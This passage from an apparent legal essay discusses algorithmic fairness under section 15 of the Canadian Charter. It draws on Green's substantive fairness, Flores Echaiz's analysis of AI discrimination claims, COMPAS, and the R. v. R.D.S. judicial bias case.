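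The practical disagreement is largely about who should deal with unequal burdens. Hinsch leaves them mostly to politics, while step two lets a claimant take them to court. Anyone who shares Justices Brown and Rowe's worry that judges are making policy may prefer Hinsch's approach, but it would leave single recipients with clean files waiting for the legislature to act.

### Green's alternative to metrics

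Green wants to replace formal metrics with "substantive algorithmic fairness". He draws on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argue that the wrong of inequality lies in social hierarchies rather than in individual decisions. His example is a college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores. This treats them equally in a formal sense, but the admissions results reproduce inequalities in their schooling.

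His method starts with the inequality rather than the model. A reformer would:

1. identify the social hierarchy behind a disparity;
2. look for ways to reduce the inequalities that people bring to the decision;
3. look for ways to reduce the harm to people who are judged unfavourably;
4. consider whether an algorithm could help with any of this, and how.

Green presents this as an escape from the impossibility results. They still hold, but reforms can make the conflict smaller or less harmful. Suppose the overpayment agency simplifies its reporting forms, and the share of single recipients with an overpayment falls from 40 to 20 percent, the same as for married recipients. A model that still finds 75 percent of overpayments with 60 percent precision would then have a false positive rate of 12.5 percent in both groups.

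The agency could also leave the model unchanged and cut the suspension that follows a flag from 30 days to three. Single recipients with clean files would lose an average of one day of support instead of 10, and married ones about 0.4 days instead of 3.75. The gap between them would shrink from 6.25 days to about 0.6, but every fairness metric would stay the same.

These figures weaken the objection that Green leaves an auditor nothing to measure, since an auditor can count overpayments prevented and days of support lost. But Green deliberately declines to put substantive equality into a formal model, and he gives neither a pass mark nor a rule for choosing between reforms. Two auditors could follow his steps and make different recommendations. Judges have complained that substantive equality under section 15 has no clear limits, and that complaint applies even more strongly here.

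Green also asks for more than Canadian law requires, since section 15 imposes no general duty to remove inequality. An auditor examining a benefits model probably can't change the housing market, even if high rents explain why a suspension of benefits is so damaging. Reducing the harm that follows a decision fits the law much better. It reduces the burden considered at step two, and it is the kind of alternative a government should have considered before defending its model. Although Sargeant and Magnusson rely on formulas, they agree that the less discriminatory alternative may be to stop using an algorithm.

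### Section 15 applied to algorithms

Lucia Flores Echaiz, a Quebec lawyer, worked through the two-step test in a chapter of Dunn, Ahmed and Martin-Bariteau's *Can't Compute*, a University of Ottawa collection. She had no court decision on discrimination by an AI system to rely on, so she used hypothetical claims. She concluded that section 15 could cover such discrimination, but that claimants would have great trouble getting the evidence.

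Some agencies keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to examine them, and some models are too complex for anyone to follow easily. People may not know that an agency has used software on them. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the Toronto Police Service initially denied using Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. The federal privacy commissioner later found that the RCMP could not account for 85 percent of its 521 Clearview searches.

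In one of Flores Echaiz's examples, Canadian courts adopt COMPAS, and Black defendants challenge it. At step one, the defendants could combine evidence of racism in the justice system with a comparison of error rates like ProPublica's. Relying on *Fraser*, she argues that the defendants would not have to explain why the tool produced the disparity. She treats the stricter view of causation held by Justices Brown and Rowe as a dissent and warns that it must not become the law.

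That part of her analysis needs updating because Brown and Rowe wrote the majority judgment in *Sharma*. The defendants would therefore also need evidence that COMPAS had created or added to the disproportionate impact, perhaps from a comparison with decisions judges made without it. *Kanyinda* makes this less difficult than she feared, because the majority accepted that a rule can contribute to harm by interacting with existing inequality.

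She expects step two to be easier, since governments use these systems in immigration, policing and employment insurance, where a bad decision can do serious damage. She cites *Ontario v. G* (2020), which concerned people found not criminally responsible for a sexual offence because of a mental disorder. Ontario kept them on its sex offender registry without the opportunities for exemption that it gave some convicted offenders. The province argued that it relied on actuarial data about risk, not on stereotypes, but the Supreme Court of Canada found that the law perpetuated disadvantage by reinforcing the idea that people with mental illnesses are inherently dangerous. An agency therefore can't defeat a claim at step two just by showing that its model rests on statistics.

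Flores Echaiz's most ambitious proposal concerns people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. In *Taypotat* (2015), a First Nation required candidates for chief or councillor to have a minimum level of education. The challenger had statistics on education among older people, Indigenous people and people living on reserves, but none on older members of his own community. The Court said that evidence must be more than "a web of instinct" and dismissed the claim. Flores Echaiz would let a court combine evidence about separate groups. If studies show that a facial recognition system works worse for dark-skinned men than for white men, and worse for white women than for white men, a woman of colour should be able to rely on both findings.

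This is a sensible inference when nobody has tested the system on women of colour, and the *Kanyinda* majority's willingness to consider overlapping characteristics at both steps gives it some support. But error rates are not always additive, so an auditor who can test the system on women of colour should do so, especially because the claimant in court usually can't.

### What *R. v. R.D.S.* adds

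Canadian legal scholarship on AI has also drawn on a case about judges. In 1993 a white police officer in Halifax arrested R.D.S., a Black 15-year-old who had stopped his bicycle while the officer was arresting another youth. The officer said R.D.S. had run into him and pushed him. R.D.S. denied running into him and said he had only been speaking to the other youth. Judge Sparks, who was also Black, acquitted him. She said that police officers had been known to mislead courts and to overreact when dealing with non-white people, but she did not say that this officer had lied.

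The Crown argued that her remarks created a reasonable apprehension of bias, meaning that a reasonable observer would doubt her impartiality. Two Nova Scotia courts agreed. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed by six to three in *R. v. R.D.S.* (1997), but the majority was divided. Four of its judges thought she had properly used her knowledge of the community, and two found her remarks troubling. The three dissenters thought she had decided the case on something other than the evidence.

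Experienced judges in the case read the same few sentences and could not agree on whether they contained bias. Methods that find bias, correct it and monitor the results depend on people recognizing it. The case also suggests that explanations may reveal less than one hopes. Judge Sparks got into difficulty because she said what she was thinking, and several judges indicated that a shorter judgment would have been safe. An agency can likewise comply with a duty to explain by listing its model's main variables, without disclosing why anyone chose them. An auditor cannot use the case to determine whether a model infringes section 15, however, because the legal test for a judge's impartiality is not a test for discrimination.

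Automated decisions are easier to examine in one respect, because an auditor can run a model on thousands of files and measure what it does, whereas a prejudiced official can conceal prejudice by giving acceptable reasons. But someone still has to interpret the results. Two auditors who disagree about how far a criminal record reflects policing would choose different variables for conditional demographic disparity and different legitimate features for Sargeant and Magnusson's formula, and could reach opposite results. Agencies often promise that a human will review a model's output, but they rarely say who that person will be or what relevant experience they will have.
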